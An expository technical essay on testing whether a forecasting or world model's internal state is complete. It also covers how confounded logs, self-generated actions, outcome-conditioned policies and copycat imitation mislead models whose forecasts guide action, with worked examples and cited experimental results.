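A high average score is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks the state, because a model that has lost part of the state could score almost as well. Sharan and colleagues consider average error a meaningful measure for financial forecasts but a poor one for language, where no short passage contains the message of a story. They suggest scoring a model only at selected steps, so that it can't do well just by getting the easy predictions right. For the lamp, that would mean scoring only the hundredth flash, but choosing that flash requires knowing in advance where the memory matters.

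## Testing whether the model's state is complete

A model's state is complete, or sufficient, if knowing the rest of the history would not improve its forecasts. The most direct test is to check whether older history predicts the model's errors on held-out data. If the state is complete and the model makes the best use of it, nothing in the past can predict the next error.

For the series made of a slow component plus white noise, the errors of the best forecast from the latest value correlate with the value before it. Adding that earlier value to the forecast raises the explained variance one step ahead from 22.6% to 29.1%, compared with 34.4% for the best forecast from the whole past. The earlier value reduces the model's squared error by 8.5%, which a test at the 5% significance level would have an 80% chance of detecting with about 90 observations.

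Unrelated series can look related if they drift slowly. This is less of a danger here than in an ordinary correlation, because the one-step errors of a model with a complete state do not drift, even if the history does. If the errors do drift, their own past predicts them, which already shows that something is wrong. Errors in forecasts several steps ahead are correlated with each other even if the state is complete, because the forecast periods overlap.

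Huang (2026) tried the test in *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model*, using a simulated series of zeros and ones in which the next value depends on the last two. Huang gave a forecaster one, two or three past values as its state, then measured how much its squared error fell when it also received the state from one step earlier.

| The state contains | Log loss | Fall in squared error after adding the previous state |
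|---|---|---|
| Latest value | 0.659 | 0.1139 |
| Last two values | 0.398 | −0.000007 |
| Last three values | 0.398 | −0.00004 |

The test detects the state that is too small and passes the other two. It can't show that the third value is useless, because it only checks for missing information.

On real data the results are less clear-cut. *PSM-WM* (Meng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained identical small predictors on the internal states of several models of human conversation, with and without the original history. RSSM, a standard design, scored 69.2 out of 100 from its state alone and 70.4 with the history added. The paper's own model scored 70.0 and 70.6. The state-only scores differ by less than a point, but adding the history helps RSSM twice as much. Even the paper's own model seems to leave something out of its state, though its 0.6-point gain may be partly noise.

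Omitted state can also affect the size of errors without affecting their direction, as with share prices in turbulent periods. Huang suggests dividing each error by the model's forecast spread, then also checking whether older history predicts the square of the result.

### Missing state or a badly fitted rule

Older history can predict a model's errors even when no state is missing. Suppose each value of a series is 0.9 times the last one plus noise, so the latest value is a complete state, but the model forecasts 0.6 times the latest value. The value before the latest one then explains 26% of the variance of the model's errors, which could be mistaken for evidence of missing state. The latest value, which the model already has, explains 32%, and once the forecast is corrected using the latest value, the earlier value adds no predictive power.

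Huang separates the two problems with a pair of small correction models:

1. Train one to predict the errors from the model's current state alone. If it succeeds on new data, the model is not making the best use of its state.
2. Train the other on the current state plus older history. If it does better still on new data, the state is probably missing something.

Both correction models must be equally flexible, or the one with more inputs may predict better or worse for reasons unrelated to hidden state. One way to match them is to give the smaller model the same number of extra inputs, taken from unrelated dates. The correction must also be flexible enough to fit the true rule. If the rule is curved and the correction is linear in the current state, older values may improve predictions only because they carry information about the curve.

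*Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents a formal test with some protection against bad fitting. The test trains one network to predict the next value from the current one and another to predict the previous value from the current one, then averages the product of their errors. If the current value is a complete state, this average is zero as long as either network is right. A correct backward rule is enough to prevent a false alarm in the example with the wrong multiplier. For the slow component under noise, the average product is 0.23 times the variance of the series even if both rules are the best possible, so the test can detect the missing state.

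Zhou and colleagues apply this to many wave-shaped functions of the values, so the test can also detect history that affects only the spread. They run the test with one past value as the state, then two, and so on until it no longer rejects. The number they stop at estimates how many past values a forecaster needs. For the slow component under noise, no finite number is exactly enough, so the estimate would tend to grow with more data.

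A positive result does not show where the model lost the information. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists three possible causes of state aliasing: the observations are insufficient, the model discards an important feature during compression, or it combines past observations incorrectly. If older observations help and the model never received them, it needs a longer input. If it did receive them, the fault is in its state or training.

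### Splitting the excess log loss

The same distinction holds exactly for log loss. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The GUI Is Not the State*, derive it for models that predict what a phone's screen will show after a tap. Let *L* be the model's log loss, *L*\* the lowest log loss that anyone with the full history could reach, *H* the history, *U* the input that the model actually receives, and *Y* the next observation. Then

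*L* − *L*\* = *I*(*H*; *Y* | *U*) + average KL(*p* ‖ *q*),

where *p* is the best possible forecast from the input *U*, and *q* is the model's forecast. The term *I* is the information about *Y* that the history contains and the input lacks. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the log loss that the model adds by not making the best use of its input.

To prove this, let *C* be the log loss of the best possible forecast from the input. The excess loss is then (*C* − *L*\*) + (*L* − *C*), and these two differences are the two terms.

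Suppose a screen looks the same whether a user has moved a file or cancelled the move, and 95% of users who reach it have moved the file. The history shows which happened, so *L*\* is 0. A model that sees only the screen and forecasts 95% has a log loss of 0.199, all of it due to missing information. If it forecasts 80% instead, its log loss is 0.293, of which 0.199 is due to missing information and 0.094 to error in using the input. More training on the same inputs can remove only the 0.094.

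In Huang's simulated series, the information missing from a state that holds only the latest value is 0.659 − 0.398 = 0.261. Analysts can't calculate the split this way for a real system, because *C* and *L*\* are the scores of ideal forecasters. They have to use the scores of the best models they can train, with and without the history. If the model with the history is poor, the estimate of the missing information will be too low.

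### Pairs of histories that look the same

An average score can hide a missing state if one hidden condition is much more common than the other. The model given only the screen can forecast "moved" every time and be right for 95% of users. But suppose the test pairs a user who moved the file with one who cancelled, and both have the same screen and the same next tap. A model that gives the same forecast for the same input will be right about only one user in each pair, however common moving the file is.

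Liu and colleagues built a benchmark on this principle, StateAliasBench, with 800 pairs of histories recorded in real Android apps. The pairs are in four groups of 200, one for each kind of hidden state: the location of a file, the content of the clipboard, the order of a list such as a music queue, and the time left on a timer. In one pair, a user confirms moving a file in one history and cancels in the other. Both histories then return to the same search page in the destination folder, and the next action is to search for the file. The search finds it only in the history where the user confirmed the move.

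Liu and colleagues used digital fingerprints of the data to check that each model's complete inputs were identical within every pair. They also replayed one pair from each of their 25 templates three times, and all 150 runs gave the expected outcome. The replays matter because an app that behaved unpredictably would make a model appear to lack information when its errors were due to chance.

The experiment varied the inputs to three models that predict screens, without retraining them. The table gives the percentage of single outcomes that each model predicted correctly, then the percentage of full pairs.

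| Input | Code2World | gWorld | MobileWorld-TEXT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current screen and action | 8.6 / 0 | 14.8 / 0 | 3.1 / 0 |
| Plus the raw history | 24.1 / 15.6 | 27.8 / 15.3 | 13.6 / 5.0 |
| Plus the state recovered from the best agent memory | 54.7 / 35.4 | 58.1 / 37.4 | 50.5 / 31.3 |
| Plus the state recovered by a purpose-trained model | 82.9 / 77.4 | 82.8 / 76.1 | 72.5 / 59.6 |
| Plus the true hidden state | 90.9 / 86.5 | 93.3 / 89.3 | 81.3 / 70.0 |

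The zeros in the first row follow from the design, so they don't measure the models' quality. A model that chose its outputs at random could get some pairs right, up to 25% of them with two equally likely outcomes. The low scores on single outcomes are more informative, because a model that always predicted one of the two outcomes in each pair would get 50%. These models scored lower, so they were often wrong about both outcomes, for reasons beyond the missing state.

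The raw history contains everything needed to work out the hidden state, so the failures in the second row come entirely from poor use of the input, which is the KL term in the split. Software that condenses the history into notes for phone-operating agents helped, but the other three memory systems tested got only 19% to 27% of pairs right. Even with the true state, the models missed 11% to 30% of pairs.

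Liu and colleagues looked for the cause by swapping the roles of two objects in a history while keeping the sequence of action types the same. For example, if one file's move succeeded and another's failed, they reversed the outcomes. The recovered state of the target object often did not change when it should have. Some errors remained even when the agent's notes recorded what had happened to both objects, so a record of events is weak evidence that a model has worked out the resulting state.

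The purpose-trained model recovered the exact hidden state in 88.6% of cases, compared with 42.5% for the best agent memory. But it learned from examples labelled with the true state, and its instructions specified which variables to recover, so its result shows that the task is feasible when someone already knows what is hidden. Liu and colleagues also chose pairs in which the hidden state decides the outcome, so these results don't show how often that happens in ordinary use. On 116 general phone tasks, supplying the recovered state helped two agents complete only two or three more tasks each.

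The opposite error is to treat two histories that lead to the same state as different. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests for both errors in sequence models of systems with known rules. When two histories lead to different states, it checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are possible after one but not the other. When they lead to the same state, it checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. Testing whether prediction errors depend on history can't replace this second check, because a state that stores too much still passes.

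### One long forecast against a chain of short ones

If a state is complete, one long forecast should agree with a chain of short ones, because the state at each step contains everything needed to forecast the next one. Researchers who simulate molecules use this check routinely, as *Machine Learning in Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Biomolecular Systems* (2022) describes. They sort a molecule's shapes into states and count how often it passes from each state to each other state over a fixed interval, which gives a table of transition probabilities. Applying the table several times should give about the same probabilities as counting transitions over the correspondingly longer interval. *Identification of kinetic order parameters for non-equilibrium dynamics* (2018) points out that this agreement is guaranteed for the full state but not for a reduced model.

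The lamp that repeats "off", "off", "on" fails the check if the state is only its latest reading. After "off", the next reading is "on" half the time, and after "on" it is always "off". Chaining these one-step probabilities gives a 50% chance that the lamp is on two steps after it was on, but this never happens.

For the slow component under noise, the gap between the direct and chained slopes is largest at five steps (0.36). It falls to 0.04 at 50 steps, because both forecasts have nearly returned to the average by then. A check at a single very long horizon could therefore miss a serious error at medium ones.

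Comparing a model's own long and short forecasts may not reveal missing state. If the model makes long forecasts by repeating one short rule, as Huang's does, the forecasts agree automatically, whatever the rule omits. The test needs a long forecast from a rule fitted directly to outcomes that far ahead. Huang also fitted a separate rule to each horizon for a simulated system with four hidden states and ambiguous readings. The direct two-step forecast and two chained one-step forecasts put about 11% of the probability on different states. A likely reason is that noise in reading the state enters the chained forecast at each step but enters the direct forecast only once.

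Agreement is also weak evidence that a state is complete. A model that always forecasts the long-run average passes at every horizon without tracking anything. And disagreement can have causes other than missing state:

- **Feeding back averages.** *Forecasting* (2020) notes that chained forecasts from nonlinear models are biased even in large samples. Suppose the next value is the square of a quantity that has a forecast of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Squaring the forecast gives 0, but the average outcome is 1. Passing on random draws from the forecast instead of its average avoids this.
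- **Sampling error.** Direct forecasts have more coefficients to estimate, so in a short record the two can differ by chance.
- **Change over time.** *Ensembled Direct Multi-Step forecasting methodology with comparison on macroeconomic and financial data* (2025) reviews earlier work in which direct forecasts are valuable both when the model is wrong and when the series is not stationary. Better direct forecasts therefore don't reveal which problem is present.

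### Running the model on its own output

Models often forecast many steps ahead with a self-fed rollout, which treats each forecast as the next observation. This can produce inputs that never occur in real data. Suppose the lamp's readings are 0 for off and 1 for on, and a model sees only the latest reading. After a 0, its best forecast is 0.5. The rollout then feeds 0.5 back into the model, but the lamp never gives that reading, so training has not determined how the model responds to it. Two models with identical one-step scores could therefore make very different forecasts from that point on. A model that keeps the last two readings forecasts the lamp exactly and never receives such an input.

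*Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting* (Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho, 2026) proves that one-step training does not determine longer forecasts if a rollout from the best one-step model leaves the range of inputs that occur in real data. The paper also shows that a rollout can reach an input that does occur in real data but has a different correct next value. In its example, the model sees two numbers. When 0 and 1 occur together in the real data, the next value is −1, but when the model generates the same pair itself, the correct next value is +1. No function of the two numbers alone can be right in both cases, but adding a label that marks generated values solves the problem.

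The error on self-generated inputs can be divided into three parts. One arises because the model was trained on real inputs, and another because the chosen type of model can't fit the generated ones. The third, the only one caused by missing information, arises because the input doesn't record which values the model generated.

Their experiments give modest support for its importance. As rollouts got longer, a simple classifier generally became better at telling generated inputs from real ones, clearly on electricity transformer data but only slightly on weather data. But when they trained new models on a fixed set of generated inputs, adding the label changed little. In full rollouts, training with the label lowered the error on the transformer data by 14% at short horizons and 4% at long ones. On the weather data, it raised the error at short horizons by 58%, with large differences between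 runs. A better label might work more consistently, but it is also possible that unfamiliar inputs cause most of the error.

In a chaotic system, an error that doubles at every step grows about a thousandfold in ten steps even if the model is perfect, so rapid error growth in a rollout is not by itself evidence of missing state. It is more informative to compare the rollout's error with that of a direct forecast for the same horizon from the same starting point, and with the size of error that the model itself implies.

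A missing state can make forecast errors grow more slowly with the horizon than the model implies. For the slow component under noise, a model that uses only the latest value gets the size of its one-step error right. Two steps ahead, it implies an error variance of 95% of the series variance, but the actual figure is 85%. An analyst who checked only for errors larger than implied would miss this.

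### What the tests can miss

*When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026) tests whether the history of a neural network's training helps predict its response to further training, beyond what its current state predicts. The two models with extra information from the history had errors 21% and 24% larger than the reference, which used the current state. But there were only six test histories, and detecting a 10% gain would have taken between 195 and 276. One of the two models fitted its 24 training histories better than the reference did but did much worse on the validation data, a typical sign of overfitting. The result is therefore very weak evidence about whether the history matters.

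**A test can miss hidden state because of how the analyst collected the data.** *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) scores, from 0 to 1, how much older observations reduce a forecaster's remaining error. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, with the velocities hidden, the score was 0.42. A controller that saw only the current positions earned 43 of 500 points, and adding two earlier observations to its input restored the full 500. But when the cart moved at random instead of under a trained controller, the score was only 0.002, although the same velocities were hidden.

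In a larger experiment, Mysore added noise to the observations of six simulated systems and expected the score to rise as the noise became more persistent. The score fell in eight of 16 combinations of system and training method. He attributes this to the first stage of his method, a random forest, which learns the noise pattern and leaves nothing for the second stage to find. But more persistent noise does not always make history more useful. In the slow component under noise, a second past value adds 6.6 percentage points of explained variance if the noise is white, 0.5 points if its autocorrelation is 0.5, and almost nothing at 0.9, because two components that fade at similar rates behave like one. Some of the falling scores may therefore have been correct.

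Given a complete state, the next observation is independent of older history. Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that this kind of independence is untestable without further assumptions. Any test that keeps false alarms at 5% for every continuous distribution detects any given dependence at most 5% of the time. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) explains that every dependent case has an independent one that looks the same to the test. For example, the distant decimal places of a state could encode the older history, which would make the state complete in a way that no finite sample reveals.

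*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) studies a weaker requirement, under which the false-alarm rate for each distribution only has to settle at 5% as the data grow. Tests that meet this requirement can eventually detect every dependence above a chosen strength. But however much data there is, any such test detects some dependences barely more than 5% of the time. These results allow for very irregular systems. Useful tests exist if similar states have similar futures. If the state takes only separate values, such as categories, an analyst can test for dependence within each value.

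A change in the system can be mistaken for missing state. Suppose readings are independent with a variance of 1, but their mean rises from 0 to 1 halfway through the record. Over the whole record, the latest reading explains 4% of the variance of the next one, and adding the reading before it raises this to 6.7%. The test treats that improvement as evidence of missing state, but within either half, past readings don't help predict the next one. Repeating the test on separate stretches can reveal the change in the system, though each stretch has less data and a slow hidden state may barely change within one. In a short record, a slow hidden state and a permanent change can look the same.

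Formal tests usually assume that the series is stationary, as Zhou and colleagues' test does. *Inference for Functional Data under Markov Constraints* (2026) explains that without stationarity, the number of dependencies to test grows as measurements become more frequent. The paper offers a method that needs far fewer tests, with theory for Gaussian processes.

All of these tests compare the model's state with the recorded history, so they can't detect anything that the history doesn't reflect. In the first section's machine example, a forecaster with the exact belief state passes them all, although opening the casing would still improve the forecast. In other cases, even the best forecaster has no reason to suspect a hidden difference. Suppose two batches of pumps have the same fault rate in normal use, but the seals in one batch fail above 60 °C. If no pump has ever been that hot, no analysis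 of the records can tell the batches apart. Someone would have to inspect the seals or heat a few pumps to find the difference.

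## Testing a forecast that will guide action

Records of cool pumps don't show what happens to a seal at 70 °C, but records in which people did take the action can be misleading too. People usually have reasons for what they do, and the data may not include them. A model trained on such data can mistake the effect of the conditions people were responding to for the effect of their actions.

### Hugging a bear

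*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a walk in a forest. A visitor meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal chance. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly, 0 for running away and 0.6 for staying at home. Suppose past visitors, who could see which bear they had met, hugged 90% of the teddies and 10% of the grizzlies. A model learns from a log that records each visitor's action and reward but not which bear they met.

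Most of the hugs in the log went to teddies:

P(teddy | hug) = 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The model therefore forecasts a payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85 for hugging. This is the observational forecast, the average payoff among people who chose to hug:

Σ P(bear | hug) × payoff(bear, hug).

Someone who decides at home to hug whatever turns up will meet a grizzly half the time. The interventional forecast uses the plain chance of each bear instead of its chance given a hug:

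Σ P(bear) × payoff(bear, hug) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

| Plan | Forecast of the model that omits the bear | True average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Go and hug whatever turns up | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Go and run from whatever turns up | about 0 | 0 |
| Go, look, and hug only teddies | the model cannot represent this plan | 0.50 |
| Stay at home | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A planner that trusts the model leaves home to hug a bear and loses 0.35 on average. A longer log doesn't fix this, because 0.85 is the correct average for the visitors it records. The bear is a confounder, like the unmeasured driver in the first section.

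The error grows with the visitors' skill. If they choose correctly a fraction *q* of the time, the model forecasts 1.5*q* − 0.5 for hugging. The forecast is 0.25, the correct value, if visitors act at random, and 1 if they are never wrong. Once *q* passes 73%, it exceeds the 0.6 for staying at home, so a log of skilled visitors can make hugging look like the better choice when it is not.

The interventional forecast of 0.25 is also the wrong one to use for someone who can look at the bear before acting, because looking first earns 0.5. Staying at home earns 0.6, so it is still the best choice. But if staying at home earned 0.4, a planner that compared only fixed actions would choose it and miss the better plan of looking first. The planner needs to forecast the result of a new policy, meaning a rule that links what one sees to what one does.

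### The backdoor correction

The direct fix is to have the model forecast which bear will appear and then the payoff of each action. This takes a lot of computation if the observation is a video image instead of one of two bears. Rezende and colleagues instead use a smaller record, made after the agent sees the bear and before it acts.

Suppose each visitor sees the bear and always forms the right intention, but in a random 10% of visits slips and does the opposite. This produces the same 90% and 10% as before. The log now also records the intention, but still nothing about the bear.

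| Intention | Action | Share of visits | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | Hug | 45% | 1 |
| Hug | Run | 5% | 0 |
| Run | Hug | 5% | −0.5 |
| Run | Run | 45% | 0 |

Among visitors with the same intention, only chance decided who hugged, so each intention group is a small randomised experiment. The backdoor correction takes the average payoff of the action within each group and weights it by how common the intention is among all visitors, not among those who hugged:

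payoff of deciding to hug = Σ P(intention) × (average payoff given intention and hug) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

The same columns also give the value of a new policy that depends on the intention. Always carrying out the intention earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

The correction works even if the intention is an imperfect guide to the bear. If visitors misjudge the bear 10% of the time and the slips are still random, the correction still gives 0.25 for hugging, though carrying out the intention now earns only 0.425. But what the visitor knew must affect the action only through the recorded intention. If visitors who meant to run sometimes hugged because the bear looked harmless up close, the correction would be wrong. There must also be some slips, because without them the log has no hugs in the "run" group to average.

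Designers of software agents can meet these conditions by logging the action that the agent's policy selects and then adding random exploration themselves. They can also log the policy's probabilities or its whole internal state, which gives the model more information but is harder to forecast. Such complete records are probably rare for decisions made by people. Rezende and colleagues give the example of a hospital, where a model could learn that leaving raises the probability of being healthy.

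### What happened in the experiments

Rezende and colleagues first calculated, without any training, what each kind of model would converge to on logs from 500 randomly generated policies in the forest. The uncorrected model's forecasts became more over-optimistic as the policy behind the log improved. The corrected model never forecast a payoff that its plan could not achieve. When staying at home was an option, its plan was always to stay.

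Models were then trained on a log in which the agent visited the forest half the time and made the right choice there with probability 0.9. Policies trained entirely inside the uncorrected model earned less than the optimal 0.6, although the model forecast more. With the corrected model, policies earned 0.6, as forecast. In a small version of the game Pac-Man, planning with the uncorrected model also earned visibly less.

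In a simulated three-dimensional maze, food appeared at random on the left or the right, and a trained agent could see it and turn towards it. The walks generated by the corrected model ended at food about half the time, as they should, while those generated by the uncorrected model did so more often. Later in training, as the agent's choices became nearly deterministic, the corrected model's predictions became over-optimistic too. This is the missing-slips problem, and Rezende and colleagues say that keeping some random exploration avoids it.

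The damage also depends on the planner. MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans with a learned model of this uncorrected kind, did surprisingly well in the random environments. One reason is that its estimate for the first action alone is correct, which steers the search away from bad branches.

### When a confounded forecast is correct

A ranger who sees a visitor hugging a bear, but is too far away to tell which kind of bear it is, should forecast 0.85. That forecast will be right on average as long as visitors keep behaving as they do, and a held-out test on later visitors would confirm it. Rezende and colleagues agree that an uncorrected model is right when the policy stays the same.

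The log can still help someone decide whether to visit the forest. The average visit yielded 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.425, less than the 0.6 from staying at home. Past visitors decided whether to go before they saw any bear, so a person who would behave like them in the forest can compare these two numbers and correctly stay at home. The mistake arises only when someone treats an action that people chose after seeing the bear as a plan made beforehand.

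But a forecast that guides action changes the policy as soon as anyone follows it. New data would then correct the model, but only after losses. Suppose the log has 1,000 visits, 500 of them with hugs, and the planner now hugs every bear. The average payoff of all logged hugs falls below 0.6 after about 357 more visits, and by then the planner has lost about 125 in total payoff compared with staying at home. Where one mistake can do serious harm, waiting for new data to correct the model is a bad plan.

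### A model's own action as evidence

In the forest, a planner overrates an action before taking it. A model that generates its own actions can also misread the world after acting. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model learns from records that list the box the expert opened and its contents, but not what the expert knew.

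After seeing the expert open a box, the model correctly forecasts a prize with certainty. If the model chooses a box itself, it picks one at random, because the expert opened each box half the time. It still forecasts a prize with certainty, but the true chance is 1/2 because the model's choice, unlike the expert's, is not evidence about where the prize is.

When the model acts repeatedly, this error compounds. Ortega and colleagues use a game with five slot-machine arms, where the best arm pays with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. The model imitates the expert without knowing which arm is best. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a chosen arm is the best one changes as follows.

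| | The model counts its own choice as evidence | The model ignores its own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Before any pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After choosing the arm | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After the arm fails to pay | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| After three choices and three failures | 0.67 | 0.01 |

When a model counts its own choices as evidence, each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen arm over any other by 0.6/0.1 = 6, while a failure divides them by only 3, so the odds double with every failed pull. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. When the model counted its choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one of them it pulled that arm 19 times for five payments. When it ignored its choices, all three runs ended mostly on the best arm. Three runs prove little, but the odds calculation establishes the direction of the bias.

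The correction is to update on the results of one's own actions but not on the actions themselves. A network can learn this if it chooses an action, an expert then reveals what they would have done, and the training penalises the difference. The episode must continue from the network's own choice. Recorded demonstrations are not enough, because when the network's choice differs from the recorded one, the record doesn't show what would have followed. Another record that begins with the network's choice may come from a different hidden situation. The problem is small when the observations nearly reveal the hidden situation.

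Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that something similar happens in language models. A model that is uncertain who wrote a paper might generate the name "Maxwell" and then treat that name as evidence that Maxwell wrote it.

One experiment tested a remedy that needs no expert. In its game, a padlock has 15 switches, and the last five switches of the code change every time. The recorded players know the code, so every switch they flip is right. A small network trained on these records came to predict with high confidence that its own guesses had opened the lock. Its delusion score, which measures the gap between its forecast of success and the true probability, was 1.39. After further training on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures, the score was 0.18. The network opened 16% of locks before this training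 and 17% after, so the training made its forecasts more accurate without teaching it the code.

A tester can detect this error by letting the model act and comparing its forecasts with what happens. In the box game, the model forecasts a prize every time but wins one only half the time. Testing it on the expert's records would miss the error, because its forecasts match those records perfectly.

### Asking for a lucky outcome

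Some methods use a forecasting model to choose actions by predicting which action people took when things went well. The Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict the next action from the past and the total reward that eventually followed. To use it, one specifies a high reward and takes the action it predicts.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails when chance matters. In their example, a safe action always pays 1. One of two gambles pays 1 half of the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The log contains each action equally often. Among the episodes that paid exactly 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used this gamble. A policy that asks for a reward of 1 copies those proportions and earns

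(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) = −0.17.

Selecting episodes by their outcome removes the gambles that lost, and more data doesn't correct the resulting bias. The bias can arise even if the people in the log chose at random, so it doesn't depend on anything they knew.

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind reliably reaches a target only if knowing the target doesn't change the probabilities of what the environment does next. Their method, ESPER, groups episodes so that an episode's group is independent of luck, then labels each episode with its group's average reward. The gamble is then labeled −2.5 even in episodes where it won, and a policy asked for a reward of 1 takes the safe action.

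On the gamble, the ordinary method averaged about 0 and ESPER averaged 1, the maximum. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the ordinary method scored 0.57 and ESPER 0.81. Raising the data from 5% to 100% of five million frames did not improve the ordinary method. On the board game Connect Four, ESPER scored 0.99, but the size of the gain is unclear because the paper reports the ordinary method's score as at most 0.2 in its text and 0.8 in its table.

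Conditioning a policy on success can also make it too cautious. Douglas and colleagues describe a game with three card choices. Playing three diamonds always wins, starting with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Among random players, those who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time, so a third of all winners started with one. A model that copies winners therefore starts with a diamond a third of the time, even though it would then play two more diamonds and win.

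Retraining on the model's own successes helps in this game. The share of diamond starts rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5 in successive rounds. The same procedure would cut the bad gamble's share in Paster's example from 1/3 to 1/5 and then 1/9, but the model would have to take some of those gambles during retraining.

A direct test is to request several target rewards, run the policy many times for each, and compare the average rewards with the targets. A second test needs only the log. It compares two models that forecast the next observation, one from the history and action alone and one that also receives the outcome label. If the label improves the forecasts, it contains information about chance events that the action did not control.

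### Copying the last action

A driver waiting at a red light keeps braking until the light turns green, then accelerates. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that software that just repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only at the moment the light changes. Its average error is therefore low, like that of a persistence forecast, but if it controls the car, it never leaves the light.

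During training, the previous action came from a driver who could see the road, so it contained some information about the state that the software would otherwise have had to work out. Once the software is driving, the previous action is its own and adds no new information.

Wen and colleagues trained imitators on six simulated robots, giving them the joint positions from the last two moments but hiding the velocities. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the ordinary imitator had a held-out error of 0.00089, compared with 0.00948 for a version trained not to depend on the previous action. But when they controlled the robot, the ordinary imitator earned a reward of 293 and the other version earned 683, so choosing between them by held-out error would have selected the worse one.

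One test for copying trains a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, once on the expert's behaviour and once on the imitator's. If the imitator's actions are much easier to predict, it is probably copying its own earlier actions. On all six robots, the prediction error for the imitator was between a third and a fortieth of the error for the expert. The imitators with the most predictable actions also tended to earn the least reward.

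The next action does resemble the previous one, so removing all information about the previous action would be a mistake. Wen and colleagues remove only the part that the next action doesn't share. Their method, which also penalizes the amount of information kept, raised the Hopper reward to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. Asking an expert what to do in situations the imitator had reached sometimes worked better. On Walker2D, a two-legged robot, the reward was 592 for the ordinary imitator, 1,296 for Wen and colleagues' method, 2,170 after 1,000 questions to an expert, and 2,428 for the expert.

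*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) presents a driving benchmark designed to expose copying by changing the destination. It takes 3,888 recorded scenes from the self-driving company Waymo and adds other reachable destinations, such as a left turn where the recorded car went straight, to make 9,096 cases. The imitation-based planner, a well-known motion-prediction network, received one second of history and controlled the car in simulation. It reached the original destinations 51% of the time but those in the larger set only 21% of the time.

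The fall is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. The network doesn't receive the destination, and each scene has about 2.3 destinations on average if the larger set includes the originals. Software that drove the same way whatever the destination should therefore succeed in about 0.51/2.3 = 22% of cases. The result shows that software can score highly on recorded routes without being able to go where someone asks, but not that the network repeats its last action. When Zhou and colleagues picked whichever of the network's six proposed paths ended nearest the destination, the success rate rose to 31%. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewards progress and penalises crashes, raised it to 50%, but collisions also rose from 16% to 22% of cases, and driving off the road from 9% to 27%.

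### Randomising some of the actions

The most reliable way to check a forecast of an action's effect is to choose the action at random in some cases. In the forest, a coin flip could decide between hugging and running on some visits, with those visits marked in the log. About 36 hugs chosen this way, which would take about 72 coin-decided visits, would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a true payoff of 0.25 from the 0.6 for staying at home, in a test at the 5% level. Each of these visits earns 0.125 on average, compared with 0.425 for an ordinary visit, so the experiment lowers the total payoff by about 22. If the coin decides only one visit in 20, the average loss per visit is tiny, but the test takes 1,440 visits.

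Randomising actions is often unacceptable, as with braking or surgery, though it may be possible when all the options seem safe. It also becomes impractical for long plans. Ten yes-or-no actions in a row allow 1,024 different plans, so random choices follow any particular plan on average once in 1,024 tries. Random actions also seldom reach the situations that matter most, because getting there usually takes skill.

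### Scoring forecasts under a changed policy

A simpler check is to carry out some actions that the people or agents in the data rarely took, and score the forecasts of what follows. This works without randomization as long as the reasons for departing from the usual action are unrelated to the hidden state. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) recommends substituting actions in this way.

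A model can fail this check even if nothing is hidden. If the data come from an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, a model that ignores the action fits them as well as one that uses it. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated agent that pushes a block to a target. The agent nearly always moves towards the block when far from it, so a model can learn to forecast that movement whatever action it receives. The paper tests several models on new goals, such as avoiding the block, that need only familiar positions and actions in unfamiliar combinations. The models broadly did worse, and so did predictors that received the true state, so adding the missing state is not enough if the data lack variety in the actions.

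Robot models can predict success for actions that fail. *MiraBench* (2026), a test of such models, describes a case in which a robot failed to lift a milk carton but the model generated a clean, successful lift, probably because its training videos mostly showed successes. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured the same tendency. They altered successful recorded actions, for example by weakening the grip or releasing an object too early, and ran them in a simulator to see which ones failed. A publicly released model rated 79% of the 484 failures as successes. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.497, so it was no better than chance at distinguishing the failures from the altered actions that still worked.

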